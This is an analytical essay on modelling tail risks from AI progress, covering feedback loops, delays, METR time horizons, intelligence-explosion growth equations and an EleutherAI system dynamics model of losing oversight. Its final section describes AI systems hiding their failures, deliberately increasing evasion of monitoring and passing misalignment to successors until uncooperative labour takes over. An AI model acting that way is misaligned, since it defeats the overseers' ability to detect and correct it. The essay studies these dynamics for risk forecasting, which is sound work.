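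In a further reply, Zaliapin and Ghil (2011) pointed out that the long tail also depends on assuming a broad, symmetric error in f. A narrow distribution, or one with its own long tail towards low values, would not produce it. Roe and Armour expected symmetry partly because f is a sum of many feedbacks, and sums of many separate quantities tend towards a bell curve. Their other reason was that the uncertainty in the human influence on the Earth's energy balance, which limits how well anyone can infer f from observations, is also roughly symmetric.

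Later work suggests that b is more often negative than positive. *Climate sensitivity increases under higher CO2 levels due to feedback temperature dependence* (Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 climate models at several carbon dioxide levels. Warming per doubling of carbon dioxide rose with the carbon dioxide level in 13 of them, and the feedback became more reinforcing with warming in 10. Zaliapin and Ghil were therefore right that the simple formula fails near f = 1, but correcting it will probably make the tail fatter.

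A missing feedback or delay can greatly change the tail of a forecast even when it hardly changes the typical outcome. In *Feedback temperature dependence determines the risk of high warming*, Bloch-Johnson, Pierrehumbert and Abbot (2015) recalculated three published estimates of the warming from two doublings of carbon dioxide, using different assumptions about how feedback changes with temperature. The 5th, 17th and 50th percentiles changed little. Depending on the assumption, the chance of more than 8 degrees of warming ranged from 2 to 13 per cent for one estimate, from 1 to 20 per cent for another, and from 11 to 61 per cent for the third.

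Forecasters can't tell from past temperatures which assumption is right, because the planet has not yet warmed enough for the change in feedback to show. Similarly, AI forecasters can measure how much today's AI tools speed up research, but they may not be able to tell from that measurement how the effect will change when AI systems do most of the work, or when one company's discoveries spread to its rivals.

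Modellers can also remove the tail by accident. Bloch-Johnson, Pierrehumbert and Abbot describe climate simulations in which 20 per cent of the parameter choices had not settled 70 years after a doubling of carbon dioxide, and the researchers disregarded those runs. A run that never settles may be a correct calculation of runaway warming, even though it looks like a program error. A climate emulator fitted to the remaining runs will leave out those outcomes too. Modellers of AI development who discard every run in which capability explodes make the same choice, and should at least report how many runs they discarded.

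### A delay that early data hardly reveal

A model can include the right balancing feedback and still be wrong about how quickly it acts. Let N(t) be the number of AI agents at work in month t, in thousands, and suppose that people can supervise 100 thousand of them. If people restrict growth in response to the current number, a simple model is

N(t+1) = N(t) × [2 − N(t)/100]

While N is small the bracket is close to 2, so the number nearly doubles each month. At 100 the bracket is 1 and growth stops. If the count takes a month to reach the people who act on it, the model becomes

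N(t+1) = N(t) × [2 − N(t−1)/100]

Both versions start from N(0) = 1, and the delayed one also needs an earlier value, N(−1) = 1.

| Month | Without delay | With a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 14.9 | 15.4 |
| 6 | 47 | 55 |
| 8 | 92 | 135 |
| 9 | 99 | 145 |
| 11 | 100 | 52 |

Without the delay, the number rises smoothly to 100 and stays there. With it, the number passes 100, peaks at 145, falls to 52 and keeps oscillating. In month 4 the two versions differ by only 3.5 per cent, which is too little to detect with a count that has a 5 per cent error.

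Calibration can make the wrong model look even better. The version without delay is the same as N(t) × [1 + r(1 − N(t)/100)] with r = 1. If the real system has the delay, a modeller who raises r to 1.02 can match the first four months to within 1.5 per cent. Yet this model never rises above 100.01, so if serious harm begins at 120, it forecasts no chance of harm when harm is certain.

A longer delay barely changes the early data either. With a delay of two months, the number in month 4 is 15.6 and the later peak is 259. A forecaster therefore learns more about the danger by measuring the delay than by fitting the early growth more closely. The delay could be estimated from how long regulators took to respond to earlier incidents.

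### When there is no way back

In the delayed model, the number of agents eventually falls below 100 again. If the supervisors had permanently lost control at 120, it would not have fallen. A model of an irreversible outcome therefore has to track the extremes of a path as well as its average.

Suppose human oversight of AI has a safety margin that averages 3 units and varies from year to year in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5. Control is lost in any year when the margin falls below zero. A model that follows only the average margin gives no chance of this. In the model with fluctuations, the chance is 2.3 per cent a year if the years are independent. If people can regain control the next year, they should expect less than one bad year in 30. If they can't, the chance that they have lost control by year 30 is

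1 − (1 − 0.023)³⁰

or about 50 per cent. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 1.5, it is about 4 per cent. The average margin is 3 in both cases, so a modeller who checks only the average will not see the difference. Volatility also matters in EleutherAI's model of the race between cooperative and uncooperative AI labour.

A missing feedback can change the volatility without changing the average. Suppose that a share φ of any departure from the average margin carries over into the next year, and that new shocks with a standard deviation of 1 arrive every year. The standard deviation of the margin is then

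1/√(1 − φ²)

If half of each departure carries over to the next year, the standard deviation is 1.15 and the chance of a margin below zero in any one year is about 0.5 per cent. Suppose the modeller has missed a reinforcing feedback, such as experienced overseers resigning after each failure, and the share that carries over is really 0.8. The standard deviation is then 1.67 and the yearly chance is 3.6 per cent, about seven times as high. The 30-year formula no longer applies because bad years now come in clusters, which makes the chance of at least one bad year lower than the formula would give.

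Zaliapin and Ghil give a physical example of a change that is hard to reverse once it passes a threshold. In their simple climate model, ice reflects sunlight, so cooling produces more ice and further cooling. If sunlight fell slowly to about 90 per cent of its present strength, the planet would freeze over. Restoring sunlight to 100 per cent would not thaw it, because the ice would still reflect so much that thawing would require about 185 per cent. A model with constant feedback, calibrated to today's climate, would instead forecast modest cooling followed by a full recovery.

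Zaliapin and Ghil thought such a freeze unlikely, because evidence suggests that the Earth can withstand significant changes in sunlight. Roe and Baker also objected that the model puts today's average temperature at 300 kelvin, while the real figure is about 288. Zaliapin and Ghil answered that they had meant to show that such thresholds exist in models with accepted physics, and had not tuned the numbers. The example is therefore good evidence that a missing feedback can hide a point of no return, but it can't be relied on to locate that point.

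### Which way the forecast is wrong

Leaving out a balancing feedback tends to make a model of harm too pessimistic. For example, a model in which attackers gain better AI tools but defenders never respond will overstate the damage. Leaving out a reinforcing feedback tends to make it too optimistic, as when a model of AI progress omits the research that AI systems do. But the direction of the error also depends on timing, on what the feedback amplifies, and on what else is missing.

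A forecast that ignores a delay in a balancing feedback is too optimistic, because the delay causes overshoot. If the delay is in a reinforcing feedback, it slows growth, and ignoring it makes the forecast too pessimistic. Suppose AI capability grows each year by an amount equal to its current level. Starting from 1, it reaches 1,024 after ten years. If each year's growth instead equals the level one year earlier, because new systems take a year to train and put to use, capability reaches only 144.

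Reinforcing feedback can also reduce risk. If AI systems speed up AI safety research, and that research makes it safer to use AI for more of the same work, a model without this loop will overstate the danger. The same systems might also speed up research on more dangerous capabilities, so a modeller's choice to include only one of these effects largely determines the result.

Omissions can also cancel out. Suppose a system has two reinforcing feedbacks, of strength 0.5 and 0.3, and a balancing feedback of strength 0.3. The net feedback is 0.5, so the gain is 2. A model with only the first feedback happens to give the same gain. Adding just one of the missing feedbacks would make the model more complete but its forecast worse, because the gain would rise to 5 with the reinforcing feedback or fall to 1.25 with the balancing one.

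Simplicity alone does not make a small model conservative. To justify that description, the modeller has to name each missing feedback, argue whether it would raise or lower the particular harm being forecast, and consider how strong it might be compared with the others.

### Whether small errors ruin forecasts in general

Some philosophers and scientists, including Frigg, Smith and Thompson, go further and argue that even a very small error in a model's equations can make its forecasts useless for decisions. They call this the hawkmoth effect, in contrast to the butterfly effect, in which a small error in a system's starting point grows until the forecast fails.

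Forecasters can address the butterfly effect by running the model from many slightly different starting points and reporting the share of runs that end in each outcome. This works if the model's equations are right, but if they are wrong, the shares may be wrong too. For this reason, *Laplace's demon and the adventures of his apprentices* (Frigg et al., 2014) considers structural error the worse problem.

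The argument depends on whether the model is structurally stable, meaning that a small enough change to its equations leaves its general pattern of behaviour intact. *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (Frigg and Smith, 2022) claims that if a model is structurally unstable and contains structural error, there are limits in principle on its ability to produce probabilities that are useful for decisions.

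Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accepted that errors in a model's structure sometimes seem to destroy a forecast's skill faster than ordinary chaos does, but questioned whether such cases are common. Frigg and Smith replied that the criticisms by Winsberg and his co-authors fail. Bschir and Braunack-Mayer (2018), in *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, argued that statisticians have many tools for handling uncertainty about a model's structure, but conceded that climate models have properties that seriously limit those tools.

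The model of AI agents without delay shows why a general verdict is hard to defend. Raising r from 1 to 1.02 made almost no difference to its path. At r = 3 the same equation becomes a rescaled form of the logistic equation, a standard example of chaos also used in the hawkmoth argument. If the number of agents again starts at 1, lowering r by a third of one per cent, from 3 to 2.99, changes the forecast for month 10 from 72 agents to 20.

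But the highest number the model can reach from this starting point hardly changes, from 133.3 when r is 3 to 133.1 when r is 2.99. A forecaster could not rely on either version for the number of agents in a given month, but could use either to determine correctly whether the number could ever pass 150. The missing one-month delay barely changed the first months but raised the peak by 45 per cent.

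The hawkmoth argument is therefore a reason to test how a particular forecast of AI tail risk responds to changes in the model's equations, but it is too general to rule out small models altogether. The argument also concerns small errors, whereas leaving a strong feedback out of a model of AI development is a large error, which can mislead a forecaster even when the model is stable.

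## Trend lines and growth equations for AI progress

Forecasters use two main surrogates for future AI development. A trend line gives a date when a measured ability might reach a dangerous level. A growth equation describes how AI systems speed up AI research, and forecasters use it to judge whether progress would accelerate even if nobody added researchers or chips.

### From a trend line to a date

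One widely used trend line comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to how long the task takes a skilled person. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50 per cent.

To turn the horizon into a forecast, a forecaster counts doublings. Early in 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A working month has about 167 hours, so a month-long horizon is log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings away. How long that takes depends on which stretch of METR's data the forecaster extends:

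| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 24 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months |

The date changes by more than a year depending on the period chosen. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the first two doubling times are 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days. The intervals don't overlap, which suggests that growth sped up, but not that the faster rate will last.

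An error in the starting horizon matters less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme parameter values. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent reduction is about a third of a doubling, which delays the forecast by four to nine weeks at the doubling times above. The correction was smaller for earlier models, so it also makes the trend slightly less steep.

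The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, and that METR warns against using them to estimate longer horizons. Nearly nine-tenths of the doublings between 12 and 167 hours are therefore beyond what the tasks can measure. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, who has worked on METR's tests, agreed that the confidence intervals are large and that there are too few long tasks. But the commenter added that differences between models are still generally significant, because most of the uncertainty comes from the set of tasks, which all the models share. METR's ranking of two models can therefore be more reliable than its estimate of either horizon.

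A forecaster must also choose the shape of the curve. The table assumes that every doubling takes as long as the last. Suppose instead that the first takes 131 days and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The month-long horizon then arrives after 14 months instead of 16, a difference that would be hard to detect. But the time needed for all the doublings together, however many there are, is

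131 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 131/(1 − 0.9) = 1,310 days

so the forecast horizon becomes infinite in about three and a half years. The starting horizon doesn't appear in this sum. A forecaster who started from one second instead of 12 hours would get the same final date, because that date depends only on the first doubling time and the assumed shrinkage. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis on LessWrong, argues that the measurements can't settle which growth path is right.

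### What the time horizon leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would be only a proxy for dangerous capability. In a note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), one of its main authors warns that people overstate its precision and stresses that it measures how much human labour a model can replace, not how long the model can work alone.

Ord compares the horizon to the mean time between failures used in engineering. A model with an infinite horizon would complete every task of the kinds tested, at any length, but it could still lack abilities that the tasks don't cover, such as creativity or learning on the job. An infinite horizon would therefore not imply infinite intelligence, and the model might not even match people in every kind of thinking.

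The 50 per cent threshold is also a poor fit for tail risk, because someone planning an attack may need only one success in many attempts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an earlier model by Ord in which an AI system has the same chance of failing in each hour of human task time. In that case

chance of success = 2^(−task length/horizon)

A system with a horizon of 25 hours would complete a 167-hour task about once in 100 attempts. Growing from a 12-hour horizon to 25 hours takes about one doubling, or three to seven months at the fastest and slowest rates in the table. Reaching an even chance of success would take 11 to 24 months. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate and ignores the chance that someone notices the failed attempts, but it shows that a harm may become possible well before the horizon reaches the length of the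 task that causes it.

### The growth equation and its threshold

Many forecasts of rapid change depend on AI systems speeding up AI research, a feedback loop that a trend line doesn't represent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 essay that projected superintelligence by 2027 through this feedback loop.

Ord begins with the form that recent models commonly use. Let A be some measure of AI capability, let k be a constant that sets the pace, and let r be the strength of the feedback:

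dA/dt = kAʳ

Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate, kAʳ⁻¹. If r is above 1, this rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the rate falls as A rises.

To find out when A becomes infinite, we can add up the time it takes to climb each small step. A step of size dA takes dA/(kAʳ), and for r above 1 the total from a starting level A₀ to infinity is

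t* = A₀^(1−r) / [k(r − 1)]

With A₀ and k both equal to 1 and time in years, t* is 1/(r − 1). Capability then diverges after 10 years if r is 1.1 and after 5 years if r is 1.2, but never if r is 0.9. The early years hardly distinguish these cases:

| r | A after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 58 | 613 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 | 8,103 |
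| 1.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 12.9 | infinite | infinite |

After the first year, A is only about 11 per cent higher when r is 1.1 than when r is 0.9. Published estimates of the yearly improvement in AI algorithms vary far more, from about threefold to tenfold.

Small errors in r near the threshold at r = 1 affect the tail much as small errors in f near 1 do in the gain formula. If a forecaster's estimate of r is normally distributed with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, there is a 16 per cent chance that r exceeds 1.2, which would make capability diverge within five years. If the forecaster leaves out a reinforcing feedback that adds 0.1 to r, the mean falls to 1 and the chance falls to 2.3 per cent.

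Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The equation must therefore fail by the date on which it diverges. Before then, it might fit well through a very large rise in capability until a limit it omits takes effect, so capability could reach a dangerous level before the date of divergence.

### Where the exponent comes from

Modellers usually derive r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed for technology in general:

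dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, L is research labour and δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above zero, the proportional growth of A slows.

If AI systems can do the research, more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Replacing L with C × A, where C is the amount of computing power, gives an exponent of

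r = 1 + λ − β

and growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.6, a β of 0.5 gives an r of 1.1 and a β of 0.7 gives 0.9. Ord notes that this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that a model of rising intelligence is still missing.

Forecasters can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate their ratio. When human researchers did the work and progress was steady, λ times the growth rate of research inputs must have equalled β times the growth rate of efficiency, so λ/β is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of inputs. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the conventional model predicts an explosion when efficiency has grown faster than inputs, which makes the ratio greater than 1. Tadepalli's survey of published estimates includes 0.83 for computer chess (range 0.53 to 1.12), about 1.2 for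 computer vision and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). The chess range includes the threshold of 1, and the language model range starts just above it.

This method assumes that the historical relationship will hold when AI systems replace people. But the number of AI systems doing research could grow much faster than companies have ever hired staff, and a million copies of one system might duplicate each other's work more than a million people would. In that case, λ would be smaller than the historical data suggest.

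### The time it takes to go round the loop

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, so that each gain in capability immediately speeds up research. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

If the generation time never falls below some minimum, the loop can complete only finitely many rounds by any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by then, however large the gains. Ord proves that capability in a model with separate rounds diverges only if the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period and the total gain has no upper limit.

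His example comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems that design faster chips. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the infinite series ends after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five take 46.5 months, and at the four-year mark the chips run at 64 times their original speed. Their speed then doubles every month, and a year later it is about 260,000 times the original.

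Ord concludes that, by default, growth keeps accelerating but never diverges, whereas in the simpler equation all accelerating growth diverges. This correction matters more for the mathematics than for oversight, because a doubling every month could still be far too fast for regulators to keep up with.

Ord also shows that a modeller can't tell from returns over a finite period whether growth will diverge. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, capability stays finite at every date, but a forecaster who has only the standard equation would conclude that it was approaching a divergence. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which would give forecasters a direct measure of the delay.

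### Whether computing power holds back research

AI research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If a shortage of experiments limits progress, adding AI researchers will eventually achieve very little. Whitfill and Wu use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, labour can largely make up for fewer experiments, and when it is below 1, each input is of limited use without the other.

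In their model, the change in algorithm quality, A, is proportional to A^φ × (research effort)^λ, where φ is the 1 − β of the earlier equation and effort combines labour with computing power. If computing power is fixed and AI systems can replace human researchers, explosive growth requires φ + λ to exceed 1 when σ is above 1, and φ alone to exceed 1 when σ is below 1. With φ at 0.6 and λ at 0.5, the relevant exponent is 1.1 if σ is above 1 and 0.6 if it is below, so whether growth is explosive depends on σ, whose value is disputed.

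To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how computing power per employee changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make an explosion plausible.

They then allowed for the growing size of the leading models. An experiment close to the scale of those models requires more computing power each year, so a laboratory with ten times the chips may not be able to run any more such experiments. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The two versions imply opposite forecasts, although both fit the past data well, accounting for 86 and 98 per cent of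 the variation.

The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time could. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that such a change could badly distort their second estimate.

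A σ below 1 still allows a large temporary acceleration. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of labour and computing power, and the two carry equal weight in research. With unlimited labour, research effort could rise 16-fold if σ is 0.8, but only twofold if σ is 0.5 and by 8 per cent if σ is 0.1. With λ at 0.5, a 16-fold rise in effort makes algorithms improve four times as fast. A forecaster concerned with tail risk therefore needs to know how far below 1 σ is, as well as whether it is below 1.

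### Spillovers between kinds of research

Models of AI software research usually hold other factors constant, such as chip design and research funding. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) instead models research in one sector as raising productivity in others, and higher economic output as paying for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

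A simple example shows how much this can matter. Let A be software and B be chip technology, both starting at 1:

dA/dt = A^0.8 × B^0.3

dB/dt = A^0.3 × B^0.8

If a modeller holds B constant, software follows the growth equation with r = 0.8 and reaches 243 after ten years. If both sectors improve, they stay equal, and each follows the equation with r = 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so both reach infinity after ten years. A model of either sector alone gives slowing growth and misses this outcome.

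The example also depends on spillovers in both directions. If the effect of software on chips is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the combined strength falls to 0.97 and growth doesn't accelerate indefinitely. Under the general rule given by Cunningham and colleagues, growth accelerates indefinitely only if the dominant eigenvalue of the table of exponents, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, exceeds 1.

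In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors produced a mathematical singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough. The simulation is evidence that weak links between sectors can matter, but the six-year figure depends on the chosen rates of automation and on equations that permit a singularity.

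Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates the probability that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration on its own, at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. Software research can complete a cycle faster than a company can build a chip factory, so the loop most likely to sustain acceleration may not be the first to cause harm.

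### Efficiency and the range of tasks

A single number for AI progress also does not distinguish between doing the same tasks with less computing power and doing new ones. In the standard equation, enough copies of a weak AI researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible and separates the two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on tasks that AI systems can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that they can do.

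An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still do slow down the rest. Capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks without increasing the supply of AI labour.

Tadepalli measures efficiency and capability each as a return to research, with 1 as the threshold. Efficiency has grown at a rate of 0.92 a year and research inputs at 0.86, both on a natural logarithmic scale, so the return to efficiency is 1.07. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon and assumes that the share of research work in tasks longer than a given length falls as a power law of that length. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. He counts only the 46 per cent of horizon growth that comes from better software and estimates a return to capability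 of 3.45.

METR's doubling time matters much less here than in a forecast of dates. Tadepalli uses 131 days. Using 196 days instead would lower the return to capability to about 2.3, still well above the threshold of 1. The return to efficiency is so close to 1 that small changes reverse the conclusion. His preferred source for efficiency, the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test, would alone give about 1.36, while the slowest rate in his range gives about 0.5.

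When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of draws. Only the return to efficiency fell short in 37 per cent, only the return to capability in 7 per cent, and both in 7 per cent. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

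Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out laboratories' need for computing power to run training and experiments, which could prevent one. It also holds the number of chips fixed, so it excludes the economic feedback that could help cause one. Better data on efficiency would narrow the spread of results but wouldn't show which omission matters more.

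Another weakness is that modellers borrow assumptions from each other. Tadepalli needed a value for how well progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another, and he took it from GATE, Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI automation. Values in similar models draw on estimates of how well capital replaces labour in the whole economy. If several models agree because they share such a number, their agreement is not independent evidence about AI research.

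### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close the feedback is to the threshold. They track AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. If u is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index, then

strength of feedback = (growth of efficiency / growth of research effort) × u × 6.5

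The 6.5 is the number of index points per unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the first ratio is 1. The strength reaches 1 when u is 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

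No study measures u directly. Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and compared this with early 2025, when the best models scored 16 points lower and the evidence did not clearly show any gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which puts the strength of the feedback at 0.56. Productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true strength may be below 0.56.

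The conclusion that AI progress has not yet become self-sustaining is reasonable, but it depends on rough inputs. One cited estimate puts the growth of algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, below the 9 per cent estimate. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so the assumption that research effort triples each year may already be out of date.

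The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year. If productivity doubled during the first 12 points and doubled again during the last four, the recent gain would be about 17 per cent a point, enough to cross the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the return is probably rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Forecasters would learn more by comparing successive models in the same laboratory than by surveying the total gain again.

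Crossing the threshold might also cause only a brief spurt of progress. Suppose an AI system has to complete two processes that need equal amounts of computing power, and AI research improves only one of them. Even if research reduces the computing power needed for that process to zero, the total falls only by half. Progress then slows until research improves the other process too.

Acceleration could also remain confined to tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. A forecaster who watched only economic growth might then see no acceleration, even as AI systems became much better at finding flaws in software. When a particular danger arrives therefore depends on which abilities improve, and a single capability index can't show that.

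Public opposition may also slow the process. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If faster AI progress provokes more resistance, and resistance limits computing power, this creates a balancing feedback that their formula for the present strength omits.

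## System dynamics models of losing oversight of AI

Growth equations for AI progress count all AI research labour together, whether it helps people oversee AI or undermines oversight. In 2026 David Johnston published a system dynamics model with EleutherAI that separates the two. He knew of no earlier quantitative model of the race between AI systems and the people overseeing them. The equations are short enough to check by hand, so readers can see where the forecast comes from.

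### Two pools of labour and a clock without years

The model covers the labour that AI systems put into building the next generation of AI. Cooperative labour tends to produce systems that people can oversee and correct, while uncooperative labour tends to produce systems that resist oversight, and both kinds of system tend to pass their trait on. EleutherAI classifies tasks rather than whole systems, so an AI system that misbehaves in 5 per cent of its tasks contributes both kinds of labour.

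Leakage is one of two ways the uncooperative pool gains labour. It happens when people or cooperative AI systems produce uncooperative labour by accident. For example, a developer might reward a model for finishing tasks and unintentionally teach it to hide its failures. EleutherAI models leakage in one direction only, because it assumes that mistakes rarely make a system more cooperative.

The second is self-propagation, in which uncooperative labour produces more uncooperative labour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a similar "misalignment cycle", in which each generation of AI agents inherits the misalignment of the agents that built it. EleutherAI sets the rate of self-propagation at 1, meaning uncooperative labour reproduces itself as effectively as cooperative labour does before leakage.

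Detection and repair work against both. The model has a stock of documented but unfixed misbehaviour, a stock of fixed misbehaviour, and a stock of evasion, which represents everything that hides misbehaviour. Evasion grows because uncooperative AI deliberately increases it and because larger, more complex AI systems are harder to observe. The observed fraction is the documented and fixed stocks divided by the sum of all three. The fixed fraction is the fixed stock divided by the same total. Only the fixed fraction holds back the uncooperative pool.

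These stocks create a reinforcing feedback loop. As the uncooperative share rises, AI systems produce more evasion and less monitoring, so a smaller fraction of uncooperative labour gets fixed and more survives into the next generation.

The model measures time by growth in AI labour instead of in years, with one unit being the time AI labour takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. The speed of AI progress multiplies the growth of both pools equally, so it cancels out of the equation for their shares. Fast and slow progress therefore lead to the same sequence of shares at different speeds. EleutherAI starts with AI labour at a fifth of human labour and a doubling time of five months, so AI labour matches human labour after 2.3 doublings, or about a year.

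### Checking the central result by hand

With its central parameters, the model has the uncooperative share settling at about 25 per cent of AI labour. To check this, let q be the uncooperative share, O the observed fraction and X the fixed fraction. Once human labour is negligible, the amount of uncooperative labour produced before any repair is

G = 0.062 × (1 − q) + q

The first term is leakage and the second is self-propagation. Repair intercepts a fraction X of this labour. It destroys 70 per cent of what it intercepts and redirects the rest into cooperative work, so total production is

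F = 1 − 0.7XG

When the stocks have settled, the observed and fixed fractions are

O = (1 − q) / [(1 − q) + 1.01F + 2q]

X = 0.56 × O

In the denominator of O, 1.01F is the evasion that comes with growing complexity and 2q is deliberate evasion. The factor of 2 means that a unit of uncooperative labour produces twice as much evasion as a unit of cooperative labour produces monitoring. The 0.56 is 1.27/(1 + 1.27), where 1.27 is the fix rate.

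The uncooperative pool captures (1 − X)G/F of new production, and its share moves towards that number. At q = 0.25, G is 0.2965, O is 0.34, X is 0.19 and F is 0.96. The captured share is then 0.81 × 0.2965/0.96, or 0.25, so the share stays where it is. Repeating the calculation for other values shows that it also returns there from either side:

| Uncooperative share | Observed fraction | Fixed fraction | Captured share of new production |
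|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.121 |
| 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.206 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.250 |
| 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.296 |

The uncooperative pool's share tends only weakly towards the equilibrium of 0.25. At a share of 0.20, the pool captures only 0.206 of new production, so a small change in the parameters can move the equilibrium a long way or remove it. If self-propagation rises from 1 to 1.04, the pool captures a larger share of new production than it currently holds at every level up to 100 per cent, and it eventually takes over completely.

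The feedback through evasion causes this sensitivity. If a simpler model held the fixed fraction at today's estimated level of 0.28, the uncooperative share would settle at about 16 per cent, and raising self-propagation to 1.04 would increase it only to 17 per cent. A modeller who left out the feedback would therefore get a somewhat lower central forecast and miss the possibility that such a small change could lead to takeover.

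The share also approaches 25 per cent very slowly. On the central path, it passes 10 per cent when AI labour is about ten times human labour, roughly 1.4 years after the two are equal. It passes 20 per cent only when AI labour is thousands of times human labour, more than five years after they are equal.

EleutherAI treats any share above 10 per cent as high risk and doesn't trust the model's details beyond that level. The equations leave out the possibility that a large uncooperative pool might attack the cooperative one directly, or that alarmed developers might move resources from expansion to safety. The model's prediction that the share passes 10 per cent is therefore more meaningful than its final figure of 25 per cent.

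### What the sampled futures can tell a forecaster

Because the parameters are so uncertain, EleutherAI repeatedly drew random values for seven of them and ran the model with each combination. The uncooperative share stayed below 10 per cent in 35 per cent of these runs. Among the runs that ended above 20 per cent, the median run crossed 20 per cent when AI labour was about ten times human labour, and the fastest tenth crossed it when the two were about equal.

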